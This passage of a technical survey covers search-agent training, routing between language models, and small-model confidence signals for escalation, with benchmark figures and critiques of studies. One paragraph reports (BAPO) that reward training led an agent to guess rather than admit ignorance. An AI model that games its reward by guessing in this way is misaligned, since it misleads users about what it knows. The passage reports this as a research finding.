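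Search penalties do the most harm on questions that need several searches. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, compared Search-R1 with OTC-PO, a method that rewards agents for using fewer searches, on a 4-billion-parameter model. On single-step questions, OTC-PO cut searches from 1.41 to 1.02 and kept accuracy at about 55%. On multi-step questions, it cut searches from 3.16 to 2.06, but accuracy fell from 45.4% to 41.3%.

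Their own method adds no penalty. Like SAAS, it compares attempts with and without search, but it then trains the model to imitate a good one. The model imitates a successful attempt from memory if there is one, or the correct attempt with the fewest searches if only searching works. This gave 46.8% accuracy with 2.60 searches on the multi-step questions.

*HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures over-searching and under-searching at each step of an agent's reasoning. To detect over-searching, it gives the model the agent's search query as a standalone question, without documents. If the model's answer is the same as before, the search was needless. To detect under-searching, a second model checks each step that the agent took without searching. Wrong steps count as under-searching, though some may be errors of logic that no search would have fixed.

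A correct final answer then earns a bonus for the share of steps free of both errors. The researchers also trained versions whose bonus covered only one error. These are the averages over seven sets for a 3-billion-parameter model:

| Errors the bonus covers | Accuracy | Over-search rate | Under-search rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Over-searching | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
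| Under-searching | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| Both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

Discouraging only over-searching saved few searches and made the agent slightly less accurate than with no bonus. Almost all the improvement came from discouraging under-searching, which was initially by far the more common error.

An agent can decline to answer when it neither knows the answer nor finds it, but training that rewards correct answers also discourages this. *BAPO* (2026) reports that such training sharply reduced how often a 3-billion-parameter agent replied "I don't know". Admitting ignorance never earns a reward, so the agent does better by guessing, which is occasionally right.

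### What a search rate can measure

Agents give no confidence score, and how often they search is not enough to judge their self-knowledge. Suppose two agents can each answer 400 of 1,000 questions from memory, and both search on 600. One may search on exactly the 600 it can't answer, while the other searches on some it could have answered and skips some it can't.

| | Searches on the 400 known questions | Searches on the 600 unknown questions |
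|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60 | 540 |
| Agent B | 240 | 360 |

Agents A and B have the same overall search rate. Agent A makes few errors of either kind, but Agent B searches on 60% of both groups, so its decisions show no self-knowledge.

The number of searches per question is no better a measure, because it depends partly on how an agent writes queries and what instructions it has. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that the most accurate agent in its comparison, GLM 5.1, made a median of 14 searches, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, made 33. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) trains an agent to work within whatever search limit the user sets, so the same agent with the same knowledge can search different numbers of times.

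After the first search, the decision to continue also depends on what the agent has found. *KnowGPO* (2026) offers evidence that its agent adapts to what it finds. The agent averaged 9.83 search rounds on questions that it solved but a GRPO agent didn't, and 10.85 on questions that neither solved. But the difference is only about one round, and an agent with no self-knowledge might also search longer on hard questions because it keeps getting unhelpful results.

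Even the over-search rate depends on whether one counts searches or questions. Wu and colleagues report that only 2.3% of the searches by their best 7-billion-parameter agent were needless. When Tang and colleagues tested HiPRAG, it searched at least once on 100% of the questions it could have answered from memory. Both figures can be right, because an agent may know the answer to a whole question but not to the narrower queries it writes along the way. But this can't fully explain the gap, because a count of needless searches similar to Wu and colleagues' came to 19.5% in the same test.

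A fairer test is to run the agent on every question with search disabled, to see which questions it can answer unaided, and then report both kinds of error, as in the example of agents A and B. This still measures the agent at only one search rate, whereas a gate's score can be tested at every threshold. Running the agent ten times on each question and counting the runs in which it searches would give a rough score, but this takes far more compute than reading the token probabilities of one draft.

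## Building a router that sees only the question

A query-only router adds almost no delay and, unlike a cascade, never generates an answer and then discards it. But it can use only the wording of the question and a record of how each model did on earlier questions. Because the record covers every candidate, the router can compare the models' chances of success, which a self-knowledge predictor for a single model can't do. So in principle it can estimate the gain from escalation directly.

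### Recording what each model gets right

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, built a record of this kind called Nine-by-30k. They took 31,027 questions from 57 datasets, on subjects such as school mathematics, medicine, law and programming, and rewrote the prompts so that a program could pick out each answer. They sent every question to the same nine models and recorded each answer's score and the price of the call. Programs did nearly all the marking, by matching letters on multiple-choice questions, running tests on code, and measuring word overlap on many of the reading questions. The team split the questions into 23,027 for training routers, 3,000 for choosing settings and 5,000 for the final test.

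Running every model on every question is expensive. For *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) spent $2,772 to record how 13 large models answered about 12,400 questions. About $500 of that was spent on using language models to mark the answers.

A router trained on faulty marks learns their errors. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, ran four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on 51,689 questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they capped answers at 256 tokens, which cut off 65% of them. A language model acting as judge gave the largest Gemma full marks on 58.3% of the MMLU questions, but when a program could find the letter Gemma chose, that letter was right 82.1% of the time. The largest model beat the smallest by 15.9 points on the judge's marks and by 28.9 points on the letters. A router trained on the judge's marks would leave the small model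 with many questions that it got wrong and the large one could have got right.

Garg and Sagtani also trained three routers to pick the cheapest adequate model for each of 12,000 instructions. The smallest model was the right choice for 79.3% of them, and the routers learned to choose it every time. Routers trained on random features or shuffled labels did the same, so the imbalance in the labels was enough to cause this behavior. Most routers instead estimate each model's chance of success separately, then compare the estimates.

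### From a question to a choice

An *encoder*, usually a small language model, converts each question into an embedding. A predictor then uses the embedding to estimate p(m), the chance that model m will answer correctly. The router chooses the model with the highest value of

U(m) = (1 − λ) p(m) − λ c(m)

where c(m) is the cost of calling the model, divided by the cost of the most expensive candidate on the same question. The weight λ runs from 0, where only accuracy matters, to 1, where only cost does.

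Suppose a question is 200 tokens long and each of three models would write 1,000 tokens in reply. At the prices Li and colleagues list, GPT-5 would cost 1.03 cents, DeepSeek-R1 0.23 cents and Qwen3-235B 0.06 cents. The router finds the 20 most similar questions in its records. GPT-5 answered 17 of them correctly, DeepSeek-R1 16 and Qwen3-235B 13.

| Model | Estimated chance | Relative cost | U at λ = 0 | U at λ = 0.2 | U at λ = 0.5 |
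|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 1.00 | **0.850** | 0.480 | −0.075 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.800 | **0.596** | 0.290 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.650 | 0.508 | **0.295** |

The choice of model depends on λ. For any two models, the formula is the gain rule with c equal to λ/(1 − λ) times the difference in relative cost. At λ = 0.2, GPT-5 would need a lead of 0.25 × 0.78 = 0.195 over DeepSeek-R1 to justify its price, but its estimated lead is 0.05.

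A drawback of relative costs is that a given λ penalises the most expensive model equally whether the call costs a tenth of a cent or a dollar. An engineer who knows what a correct answer is worth can subtract actual prices instead. If a correct answer is worth ten cents, DeepSeek-R1 scores 0.80 − 0.023 = 0.777 and GPT-5 scores 0.85 − 0.103 = 0.747. In live use the router also has to estimate the cost, since it doesn't know beforehand how much each model will write.

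### Ways to estimate the chances

The example used *nearest neighbours*, which needs no training beyond storing the record but gives noisy estimates. GPT-5's lead over DeepSeek-R1 came from one question in 20, which could easily be luck. Averaging over more neighbours reduces the noise but brings in questions that are less like the new one. Lu and colleagues used 750 neighbours from about 300,000 stored questions. With that many neighbours, the estimate reflects how the models do on a general kind of question more than how they will do on this one.

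The method is also easy to update. To add a model, one runs it on some of the stored questions and records its marks. *Generalising LLM Routing using Past Performance Retrieval* (Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and Gourru, 2026) compared plain averaging with a router that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Averaging did as well or better on five benchmarks, and such routers still worked with as little as 1% of the historical data.

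A router can estimate much of each model's performance in advance by *clustering* questions. Avengers-Pro sorts its training questions into 64 groups with similar embeddings and records each model's accuracy in each group. This 64-row table is its only information about the models. When a new question arrives, the router assigns it to a group and looks up the models' accuracies for that group.

A *correctness classifier* is a small neural network, trained on the recorded marks, that takes the question's embedding and outputs the probability that each model will answer correctly. It can detect features that distance between embeddings obscures, such as a single word that makes a problem much harder.

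*Hybrid LLM* (Ding, Mallick and colleagues, 2024) trains a classifier to choose between a small and a large model. The classifier predicts the *quality gap*, the small model's answer score minus the large model's, instead of whether either answer is right. In the simplest version, the training label is 1 if the gap is zero or more and 0 otherwise. Since both models' answers vary, a better version samples several answers from each and uses as its label the share of comparisons in which the small model does at least as well, so three out of ten gives a label of 0.3.

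When the large model is nearly always slightly better, almost every label is close to 0 and the classifier has little to learn from. Hybrid LLM allows some slack, t, and counts the comparisons in which the gap is at least −t, meaning that the small model scores at most t below the large one. If seven of the ten comparisons meet this condition, the label is 0.7. These labels have an advantage over closed-book correctness because they favor the small model when both models do equally badly on a question.

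*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) trains routers mainly on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Votes on any one pair of models are scarce, so the researchers grouped the models into tiers by rating. They treated any contest between a model from the top two tiers and one from the third as "strong" against "weak". They added comparisons judged by GPT-4 and exam questions with known answers.

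One version of RouteLLM combines a vector for each model with the question's embedding to give a score s, and estimates the strong model's chance of winning as

P(strong wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_strong − s_weak)))

With scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the chance is 0.69, so a router with a threshold of 0.5 calls the strong model. People can vote on responses to requests that have no reference answer, such as a request for a poem or a letter of complaint, but their votes are a poor guide to correctness. If both models get a fact right and voters prefer the strong model's style, the label favours calling the strong model even though the weak model's answer was already correct.

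*Latent-ability* models come from the theory of school testing. They assign each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and estimate the chance of success as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where a is positive and sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If two models have abilities of 2 and 1, their chances on a question with a = 1 and b = 1 are 0.73 and 0.50. On a harder question, with b = 3, they fall to 0.27 and 0.12. The stronger model is ahead on every question, so a router built on this formula can save money but can never be more accurate than the best single model.

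To predict more accurately, a router needs several ability scores for each model. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical method that scores models this way, but uses it to analyse test results, not to route questions. The simplest version calculates a model's chance of success as (1 − difficulty) × aptitude for the topic. On a programming question with a difficulty of 0.2, models with programming aptitudes of 0.9 and 0.6 have chances of 0.72 and 0.48, while on a medical question the order might be reversed. Replacing the multiplication with a small neural network gave more accurate results.

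### The routing plateau

These designs differ, and their inventors usually report that theirs beat earlier ones. In a study released in June 2026 and later revised, Lu and colleagues compared 21 methods on Nine-by-30k and four public benchmarks, with pools of 9 to 112 models. They paired the methods with six encoders, tried up to 15 network designs for each combination, and used the validation questions to choose among them. The table gives the accuracy of seven methods, averaged over the encoders and ignoring cost.

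| Method | Approach | RouterBench | Nine-by-30k | All five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | Nearest neighbours | 80.39% | 68.36% | 76.95% |
| Avengers-Pro | Clusters | 80.34% | 68.31% | 76.79% |
| P2L | Comparisons between pairs of models | 80.31% | 67.95% | 76.50% |
| MLP | Correctness classifier | 80.29% | 67.98% | 76.46% |
| EmbedLLM | Latent factors | 80.32% | 67.81% | 76.38% |
| IRT-Router | Latent abilities | 77.49% | 66.49% | 72.37% |
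| Hybrid LLM | Quality gap | 71.67% | 60.46% | 66.12% |

A method called Zooter had the highest average, 77.01%. On a typical benchmark, the five best methods were within 0.22 points of one another, and none of the differences the researchers could test was statistically significant. The result hardly changed when they took cost into account. They call this pattern the routing plateau.

IRT-Router's low average in the table reflects instability more than a poor method, since it scored about 80.3% on RouterBench with five of the six encoders and 63.6% with the other. Hybrid LLM, which also scored low, was designed for two models, not nine or more. It got exactly the same score with every encoder, which suggests that the question had no influence on its choices.

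The plateau is far below the oracle, which beat even the best combination of method and encoder by 10.6 to 29.4 points, depending on the benchmark. The gap was largest on the benchmark with 112 models, where the oracle has 112 chances to find a right answer.

The plateau also seems very close to the best single model's score. On RouterBench, a method called TagRouter scored exactly 80.27% with each of three encoders, and IRT-Router got the same score with four. The most likely explanation is that both had learned to send every question to one strong model. If so, nearest neighbours improved on that model by only 0.12 points. On Nine-by-30k, the recurring score is 67.34%, and nearest neighbours improved on it by about one point.

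### Which model is better, or which question it will fail?

Lu and colleagues think that routers mostly learn which models are better on average, and little about which particular questions a model will fail. To test this, they separated out the questions that no more than about 30% of the models (or three models, in small pools) answered correctly. These hard questions made up 14% of Nine-by-30k but accounted for 65% of the gap between the routers and the oracle. Across the five benchmarks, they accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap.

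That alone proves little, because any imperfect router will do worse when few of its options are right. If one model in nine has the answer, a random choice fails 89% of the time. The routers' choices are more telling, because they were much the same on hard questions as on all questions. The routers still favoured the model with the best overall record, although the correct answers to hard questions were spread much more evenly across the pool.

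The researchers also measured how well each router ranked the models on a given question. AUROC can't measure this because it compares different questions for one model. They used *concordance*, which is how often the router gave the higher score to the model that was right, across all pairs where one model was right and the other wrong on the same question. As with AUROC, guessing gives 0.5.

A router can score well on concordance without using any information about individual questions. Suppose only model A is right on 15 questions and only model B is right on five others. A router that always ranks A first has a concordance of 0.75. On Nine-by-30k, nearest neighbours had a concordance of 0.665, and the other 11 methods ranged from 0.637 to 0.667. On another benchmark, R2-Bench, nearest neighbours reached 0.887, but a fixed ranking of the models might also score highly there. No trained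 router beat nearest neighbours by more than 0.006 on any benchmark.

On one benchmark, some pairs of routers disagreed on up to 70% of questions, but their gains and losses nearly cancelled out. On Nine-by-30k, when two routers chose different models, exactly one succeeded in about 14.5% of cases, and the typical net advantage was only 1.1 points. If one router had found a signal the other lacked, it should have won more of these cases.

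Too little training data could also explain these results, so Lu and colleagues enlarged the training set from 23,027 to 302,371 questions and retrained eight of the routers, keeping the same nine models and test questions. The extra data raised the routers' average accuracy by 0.47 points. Fine-tuning the encoder for routing on the original data raised it by 0.42, and using a larger encoder raised it by 0.13. All three changes together raised it by 1.24 points to 69.38%, still 13.27 points below the oracle. Nearest neighbours, with the extra data and the larger encoder but no fine-tuning, also scored 69.38%.

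Thirteen times as much data closed less than a tenth of the gap. A shortage of data is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, at least for these designs, but the experiment can't show whether the question contains the missing information. When a question gives little sign of which model will succeed, even a perfect router that sees only the question would choose the model with the best record.

### Routers against a lookup table

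LLMRouterBench, released in January 2026, reaches a similar result with different models and routers. It covers 21 datasets and 33 models. Li and colleagues report over 400,000 instances, each a model's response to one question, although their detailed count is 391,645. They divided the models into 20 small ones, with around 7 billion parameters, and 13 large ones that differ widely in price. They trained the routers on 70% of the questions and tested them on the rest, using five random splits.

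With the small models, the four leading routers had similar accuracy, although one trained about 14 billion parameters and another, the clustering router Avengers, trained no neural network. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter encoder with one of 23 million made no significant difference to the three routers tested. The leaders scored close to a "dataset oracle", which sends every question in a dataset to that dataset's best model. On the 410 test questions that three or fewer of the 20 models got right, Avengers chose a correct model 24.6% of the time.

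GPT-5 was the best single model among the large ones. The best router's average accuracy was about 4% higher than GPT-5's in relative terms, and the largest cost saving at equal accuracy was 31.7%. Several routers didn't match GPT-5 at any setting. One was the automatic router from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many firms' models. That router's accuracy was 24.7% lower than GPT-5's in relative terms.

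Li and colleagues conclude that commercial routers don't reliably beat the best single model, but they tested only one, OpenRouter's. They couldn't change the pool of models it chose from, but the pool included GPT-5, so a lack of strong models can't explain its low score. OpenRouter may, however, have tuned it for price or speed as well as accuracy.

GPT-5 averaged 65.6% over the ten datasets. Based on the published scores, a lookup table that picked the best model for each dataset in hindsight would have averaged 68.8%. That is a relative gain of 4.9%, more than the best router achieved. Well over half of the gain comes from SWE-Bench, a set of software repair tasks on which GPT-5 scored 15.8% and two other models scored 34.6%. A router could get that part of the gain just by recognising software repair tasks and sending them to either of those two models.

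A router can also save money by sending every question of one type to the same model. On the factual questions of SimpleQA, Qwen3-235B scored 53.8% for a total of 20 cents, while GPT-5 scored 47.9% for $57.25, so sending them all to Qwen instead of GPT-5 would have been cheaper and more accurate.

Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, tried such a table on 14 newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Lee used 294 questions, divided equally among seven types of task and three languages, and ran everything twice with identical settings. The temperature was 0, which should remove the randomness from the models' choice of words, but 5.37% of the marks still changed between runs.

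At least one other model was right both times on 29 of the questions that the best single model got wrong. A table that assigned one model to each type of task corrected 21 of these errors. Taking language into account corrected two more, which left six for a better router to correct. The version of the table that Lee adopted answered 262 questions correctly for $3.33, while the best single model answered 245 correctly for $7.69.

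Those figures overstate how well the table works, because Lee chose its entries using the same questions that tested it. With 14 models and only 42 questions of each type, the model that scored best on a type may have done so by chance. Each type of task also came from a single dataset, so the table may have matched models to datasets rather than to types of task. A table like this also has no entry for a new type of question, a problem that learned routers share in a less obvious form.

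### How much of the oracle gap is luck?

Part of the oracle's lead is credit for lucky answers that no router could have predicted. Chen separates this credit from the part of the gap that a router could conceivably close:

oracle − router = (ceiling − router) + luck

The ceiling is the accuracy from choosing the model most likely to answer each question correctly. Luck is the extra accuracy from choosing after the models have answered.

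Chen estimated both from 30 answers per question by each of 11 open models. Luck added 0.37 points to the oracle's score on GSM8K's school mathematics, 3.54 on harder competition problems and 5.10 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On GSM8K it came from only 13 of the 500 questions, because at least one model was right every time on nearly all the others. The best single model scored 96.32% on GSM8K, the ceiling was 98.98% and the oracle reached 99.35%, so luck made up about an eighth of the oracle's lead over that model. These estimates probably understate luck slightly, because even with 30 answers the model that looks best on a question is sometimes just the luckiest.

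Fowler and colleagues found a larger share, using ten answers from each of 21 models on 16 benchmarks. The best single model on each benchmark averaged 82.4%, while an oracle that counted as right whenever any model's single answer was right averaged 91.7%. After the researchers corrected for chance, choosing the best model for each question in advance averaged 88.8%. By these figures, luck accounts for about 2.9 of the 9.3 points, or nearly a third. Most of the researchers work for Martian, which develops routers and has an interest in a large remaining gap, though their correction reduces it. The correction extrapolates from ten answers, but their simulations suggest that the bias follows a simple pattern only with about 50.

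Lu and colleagues checked the gap between the oracle and the best router in their own results by collecting ten answers from each of the nine models to all 5,000 test questions. They counted a model as right on a question if most of its ten answers were right. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, and its lead over the best router fell from 14.3 to 13.3 points, so about 93% of the gap remained.

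This only partly answers the objection, because a majority vote doesn't measure the ceiling. The table shows two invented questions, each put to three models ten times. The single-answer column assumes the models' answers are independent.

| Right answers out of ten | Oracle from single answers | Oracle from majority votes | Ceiling for a router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3 and 2 | 78% | 100% | 60% |
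| 4, 3 and 2 | 66% | 0% | 40% |

The vote counts a model that is right 60% of the time on the first question as always right, and one that is right 40% of the time on the second as always wrong. These errors may roughly cancel over 5,000 questions, but the published totals don't show whether they do. Using each model's average mark instead, as Chen did, would come closer to the ceiling. Lu and colleagues also kept the router's accuracy from the original single answers, so the two sides of the comparison use different marks.

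Repeated sampling can't remove marking errors that recur every time. Reading and open-domain questions make up two thirds of Nine-by-30k's test set, and many of them give partial credit for words that match the reference answer. A model that habitually answers in a short phrase may outscore one that gives the same fact in a sentence, and the difference will look like a gain available from routing. The best router trailed the oracle by 15.6 points on these questions, compared with 6.5 on mathematics, where a program checks the number or formula. Answer wording may explain part of the difference between those two gaps.

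A router that sees only the question may fall short of even a perfectly measured ceiling, because two problems can look equally difficult until a model tries them and makes a mistake on one. Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers evidence from an attempt, such as part of an answer or the first model's confidence in it, though the first model must then do some of the work before the router chooses.

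## Using the small model's own confidence to escalate

Beyond the question, the evidence that takes a router the least extra computation to get comes from the small model. As the model processes the question, its *hidden states*, the activations that pass from one layer to the next, may show whether it will succeed. Once it has answered, the router can also use its word probabilities and its own assessment of whether the answer is correct.

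Early cascades judged the finished answer. FrugalGPT (2023) trains a separate small language model to score each answer and calls the next model if the score is too low. AutoMix (2023) has the small model score its own answers, without training a scorer. The model answers a question about a given text, then uses four worked examples in its prompt to estimate the probability that the text supports its answer. Self-REF (2024) fine-tunes the small model to end each answer with a confidence token, whose probability serves as the score.

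The table lists the main signals that later studies compare.

| Signal | What it measures | Available | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the question | Hidden states after reading the question | Before answering | Hidden states |
| Self-assessment | Probability of "yes" when asked "Can you answer this?" | Before answering | Token probabilities |
| Token probability | Average probability of the answer's tokens | After answering | Token probabilities |
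| p(True) | Probability of "true" when asked to judge the answer | After answering | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | A number the model writes | With the answer or after it | Text only |
| Agreement | Similarity of several sampled answers | After several answers | Text only |
| Probe on the answer | Hidden states at the end of the answer | After answering | Hidden states |

Probes also need training questions with marked answers. The other signals need marked answers only for choosing a threshold.

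### Comparing eight signals

Chuang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Confident or Seek Stronger*, tested eight signals on 14 datasets and eight small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The datasets cover school mathematics, common sense, conversation and general exam questions. The small models could escalate to Llama 3.1 70B or GPT-4o mini.

Two of the signals average the token probabilities in different ways. One takes the ordinary mean, or, on multiple-choice questions, the probability of the chosen letter. The other uses *perplexity*, which for an answer of N tokens is

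perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

The confidence score is 1 divided by the perplexity, which equals the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.7 and the geometric mean is 0.52. A single low-probability token, such as the name of a state, therefore lowers this score more than it would lower the ordinary mean.

The agreement signal compares the words in five sampled answers. If three answers are "Idaho" and two are "Texas", 13 of the 25 pairings match (counting each answer paired with itself), so the agreement is 0.52. The other signals were p(True), confidence stated with the answer, confidence stated in a second reply, and two probes. Both probes were four-layer networks that took hidden states from the eighth-to-last layer. One was trained on questions from the test dataset's training set, and the other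 was trained only on the remaining 13 datasets.

The two probes and perplexity were consistently the three best signals for routing, and stated confidence consistently did poorly. p(True) was erratic. For Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, it separated right from wrong answers well on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, but not on CommonsenseQA. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) notes that earlier experiments by Mahaut and colleagues gave similar results.

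Stated confidence may work better in stronger models, since Gemini 3.5 Flash's confidence scores did help decide when to search. Chuang and colleagues also dropped questions when a small model didn't give a usable confidence score. A working system would need a rule for those.

The probe trained on other datasets did well, but this was a fairly easy test of transfer because many of the datasets are similar. Four of the 14 are mathematical word problems and eight test common sense, so a probe tested on one set of word problems had trained on the other three.

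With a good confidence signal, the small models did nearly as well as the large ones on the questions they were most confident about. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, a 4-billion-parameter model nearly matched GPT-4o mini on the 20% of questions where its confidence was highest. Those questions are presumably easy for both models, so a cascade should let the small one answer them.

### Choosing a threshold before the questions arrive

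To escalate 30% of questions, an engineer needs to know which score 30% of them will fall below. Chuang and colleagues found that this threshold depends mainly on the small model and the confidence signal. For a given model and signal, the curves of confidence scores had nearly the same shape across all 14 datasets, but the shape changed with a different model or signal.

They used this regularity to set thresholds for datasets they treated as new. For each one, they pooled the questions from the other 13 datasets, sorted them into 30 bins by confidence, and drew 10% from each bin. The resulting sample has the same spread of scores as the pool. They called it calibration data, although they used it to choose thresholds, not to make the scores match the observed accuracy.

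In tests with perplexity and with the probe trained on other datasets, the method's accuracy at each planned call rate was close to that of thresholds fitted on the new dataset itself. An engineer could therefore launch a cascade with roughly the intended call rate before collecting any questions from users.

But the regularity also exposes a weakness in the scores. Suppose a model's scores have the same distribution on two datasets, with an average of 0.75, but the model gets 90% of one dataset right and 60% of the other. One threshold would escalate the same share of both, although the model's error rate is four times as high on the second. The scores also can't be well calibrated on both datasets, because their average would have to equal the model's accuracy on each. Fixing this requires recalibrating the scores with marked answers to the new questions.

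The distribution can also shift with the language of the question. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) pooled questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu and escalated the half with the lowest confidence. With Alibaba's Qwen3 on a reading test, the highest and lowest escalation rates among the languages differed by 30 percentage points. Over nine combinations of model family and test, the average escalation rate was 44% for English and 53% for Bangla. Using a separate threshold for each language removed the difference and hardly changed overall accuracy.

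### Grading the router apart from the large model

A cascade's accuracy is a poor measure of the small model's confidence signal, because it also depends on the large model. Suppose a small model gets 60% of questions right and a router escalates half of all questions at random. If the large model is right 95% of the time, the cascade scores 77.5%. A better router might also escalate half the questions but include 65% of the small model's errors among them. If its large model is right only 70% of the time, though, the cascade scores just 71%.

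Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems*, therefore first grade a router by its AUROC for predicting whether the small model is right. Their framework, RouterXBench, then measures the cascade's accuracy at low and moderate rates of calls to the large model, and how many calls the cascade needs to come close to the large model's accuracy. It also repeats the tests on new datasets.

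For open-ended instructions, which have no reference answer, the label still depends on the large model, GPT-5. It grades its own response and the small model's, and the small model counts as right if it scores at least as high. GPT-5 might give higher scores to responses in its own style.

Detecting questions that neither model can answer also raises this AUROC. Wu and colleagues give the example of a question about a biome with cold winters and pine forests. Both models chose taiga, but the reference answer was deciduous forests, which seems to be wrong.

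### Combining the layers

Wu and colleagues' own router, ProbeDirichlet, uses the small model's hidden states after it has read the question. At each layer, it averages the states over all the question's tokens to get one vector, z. It then combines the layers as a weighted sum:

ẑ = Σ αₗ zₗ

A linear classifier turns the result into a prediction. The weights αₗ add up to 1 and are the same for every question. Training learns a positive number βₗ for each layer, and the finished router uses the weights

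αₗ = βₗ / Σ βⱼ

With three layers and β values of 1, 2 and 5, the weights would be 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625. During training, however, the router draws its weights at random from a *Dirichlet distribution*, a distribution over sets of positive numbers that add up to 1, with averages set by the β values. One training step might use 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60, and the next 0.20, 0.15 and 0.65. This variation keeps the classifier from relying too heavily on one layer.

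Wu and colleagues trained the router on 12,000 questions, split equally among general instructions (Alpaca), exam questions (MMLU) and mathematics (Big-Math). The small model was Llama 3.1 8B and the large one was GPT-5. The table compares AUROCs, averaged over test questions from the same sources and from three new ones.

| Signal | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| ProbeDirichlet | 0.687 | 0.655 |
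| Classifier on text embeddings | 0.595 | 0.552 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.573 | 0.548 |
| Margin between the top two options | 0.520 | 0.497 |
| Asking the model | 0.500 | 0.505 |
| Highest raw token score | 0.497 | 0.493 |
| Token entropy | 0.490 | 0.513 |

The random weighting contributed little. The weighted and plain averages of all the layers differed by 0.007, which could be chance because each result comes from a single training run. Using several layers clearly helped, since the plain average reached 0.680 in-distribution and the final layer alone reached 0.539.

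ProbeDirichlet's advantage over other signals was smaller when measured by calls to the large model. A random router has to escalate about 90% of questions, on average, to recover 85% to 95% of the accuracy gap between the two models. ProbeDirichlet had to escalate about 82% in-distribution and 85% out-of-distribution, compared with about 85% and 87% for semantic entropy, the best of the other signals.

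### What the probe learns from its training questions

The new test sets resemble the training sets. Magpie contains general instructions like Alpaca's, MATH contains mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. When Wu and colleagues added the training sets one at a time, the AUROC rose mainly on related test sets.

| Test set | Trained on Alpaca | Alpaca and Big-Math | Alpaca, Big-Math and MMLU |
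|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.719 | 0.716 | 0.720 |
| Magpie (new) | 0.728 | 0.743 | 0.741 |
| Big-Math | 0.492 | 0.665 | 0.662 |
| MATH (new) | 0.580 | 0.726 | 0.739 |
| MMLU | 0.494 | 0.511 | 0.679 |
| MMLU-Pro (new) | 0.484 | 0.496 | 0.612 |

Adding a subject didn't harm the predictions on earlier ones, which is encouraging for training a router on varied questions. Wu and colleagues conclude that hidden states contain a signal of difficulty shared across tasks. But a probe trained on instructions and mathematics predicted success on exam questions barely better than chance, and it should have done better if it had learned such a signal. More training data is unlikely to explain the later improvement, because doubling the data from a single source made little difference. The probe more likely learned separate signals of difficulty for each kind of question.

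This also helps explain why Chuang and colleagues' probe did so well when trained on 13 other datasets. The datasets were varied enough that they nearly always included something similar to the test questions.

### Why simple scores succeed in one study and fail in another

Chuang and colleagues found perplexity to be among the best signals, while Wu and colleagues found three scores based on output probabilities to be close to guessing. Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of small model can't fully explain the difference. The tasks differed more. Most of Chuang and colleagues' datasets have short or multiple-choice answers, where a low probability usually means doubt about the answer itself. In an open-ended reply to an instruction, a low probability may only mean that there were several good ways to phrase a sentence.

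That might explain the poor results on Alpaca and Magpie, but both studies also used MMLU. In a third study, *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, Nguyen (2026) tested the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, which ranks answers in the same order as perplexity. Its AUROC was 0.650 with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, whereas Wu and colleagues' three scores averaged between 0.47 and 0.51 over the four subject groups with the same model and benchmark.

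The most likely cause is when and how the researchers measured the scores. Nguyen averaged over the whole generated answer. Wu and colleagues don't specify which tokens they used for the simple scores, but their probe works before the answer begins. If the simple scores came from the same point, they measured the model's uncertainty about the first token of its reply. When a reply begins with an explanation, that token may be "The" or "To", and its probability has little to do with whether the answer is right. Running both kinds of score on the same set of saved answers would show whether this is the cause.

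*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) shows how much the choice of confidence measure can matter. The small models had 360 million to 1 billion parameters, and their average token entropy was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 combinations of model and dataset, whether the answers were right or wrong. In one example, a model chose option D with zero token entropy, but five sampled answers were D, A, B, D and C. Their semantic entropy was 1.92 bits, so the system escalated the question to the larger model, which answered correctly.

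Those two results are hard to reconcile, because a model almost certain of D would hardly ever produce four different letters in five draws from the same distribution. The entropy and the samples probably came from different prompts or settings. If so, the finding that token entropy is useless in very small models may not hold. Mudgal also used only 20 to 50 questions for each combination.

Confidence is also less useful for deciding when to escalate if the questions are hard. Hossen and colleagues used the difference in probability between a small model's top two multiple-choice options to predict which of its errors a larger model would correct. The average AUROC was 0.705 for classifying topics, 0.612 for reading comprehension and 0.510 for a multilingual exam. On the exam, the small models got only 15% to 21% of questions right, and 63% to 86% of the fifth of answers with the highest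 confidence were wrong. The larger models also failed on most of these questions, which makes corrections harder to predict than the small model's errors.

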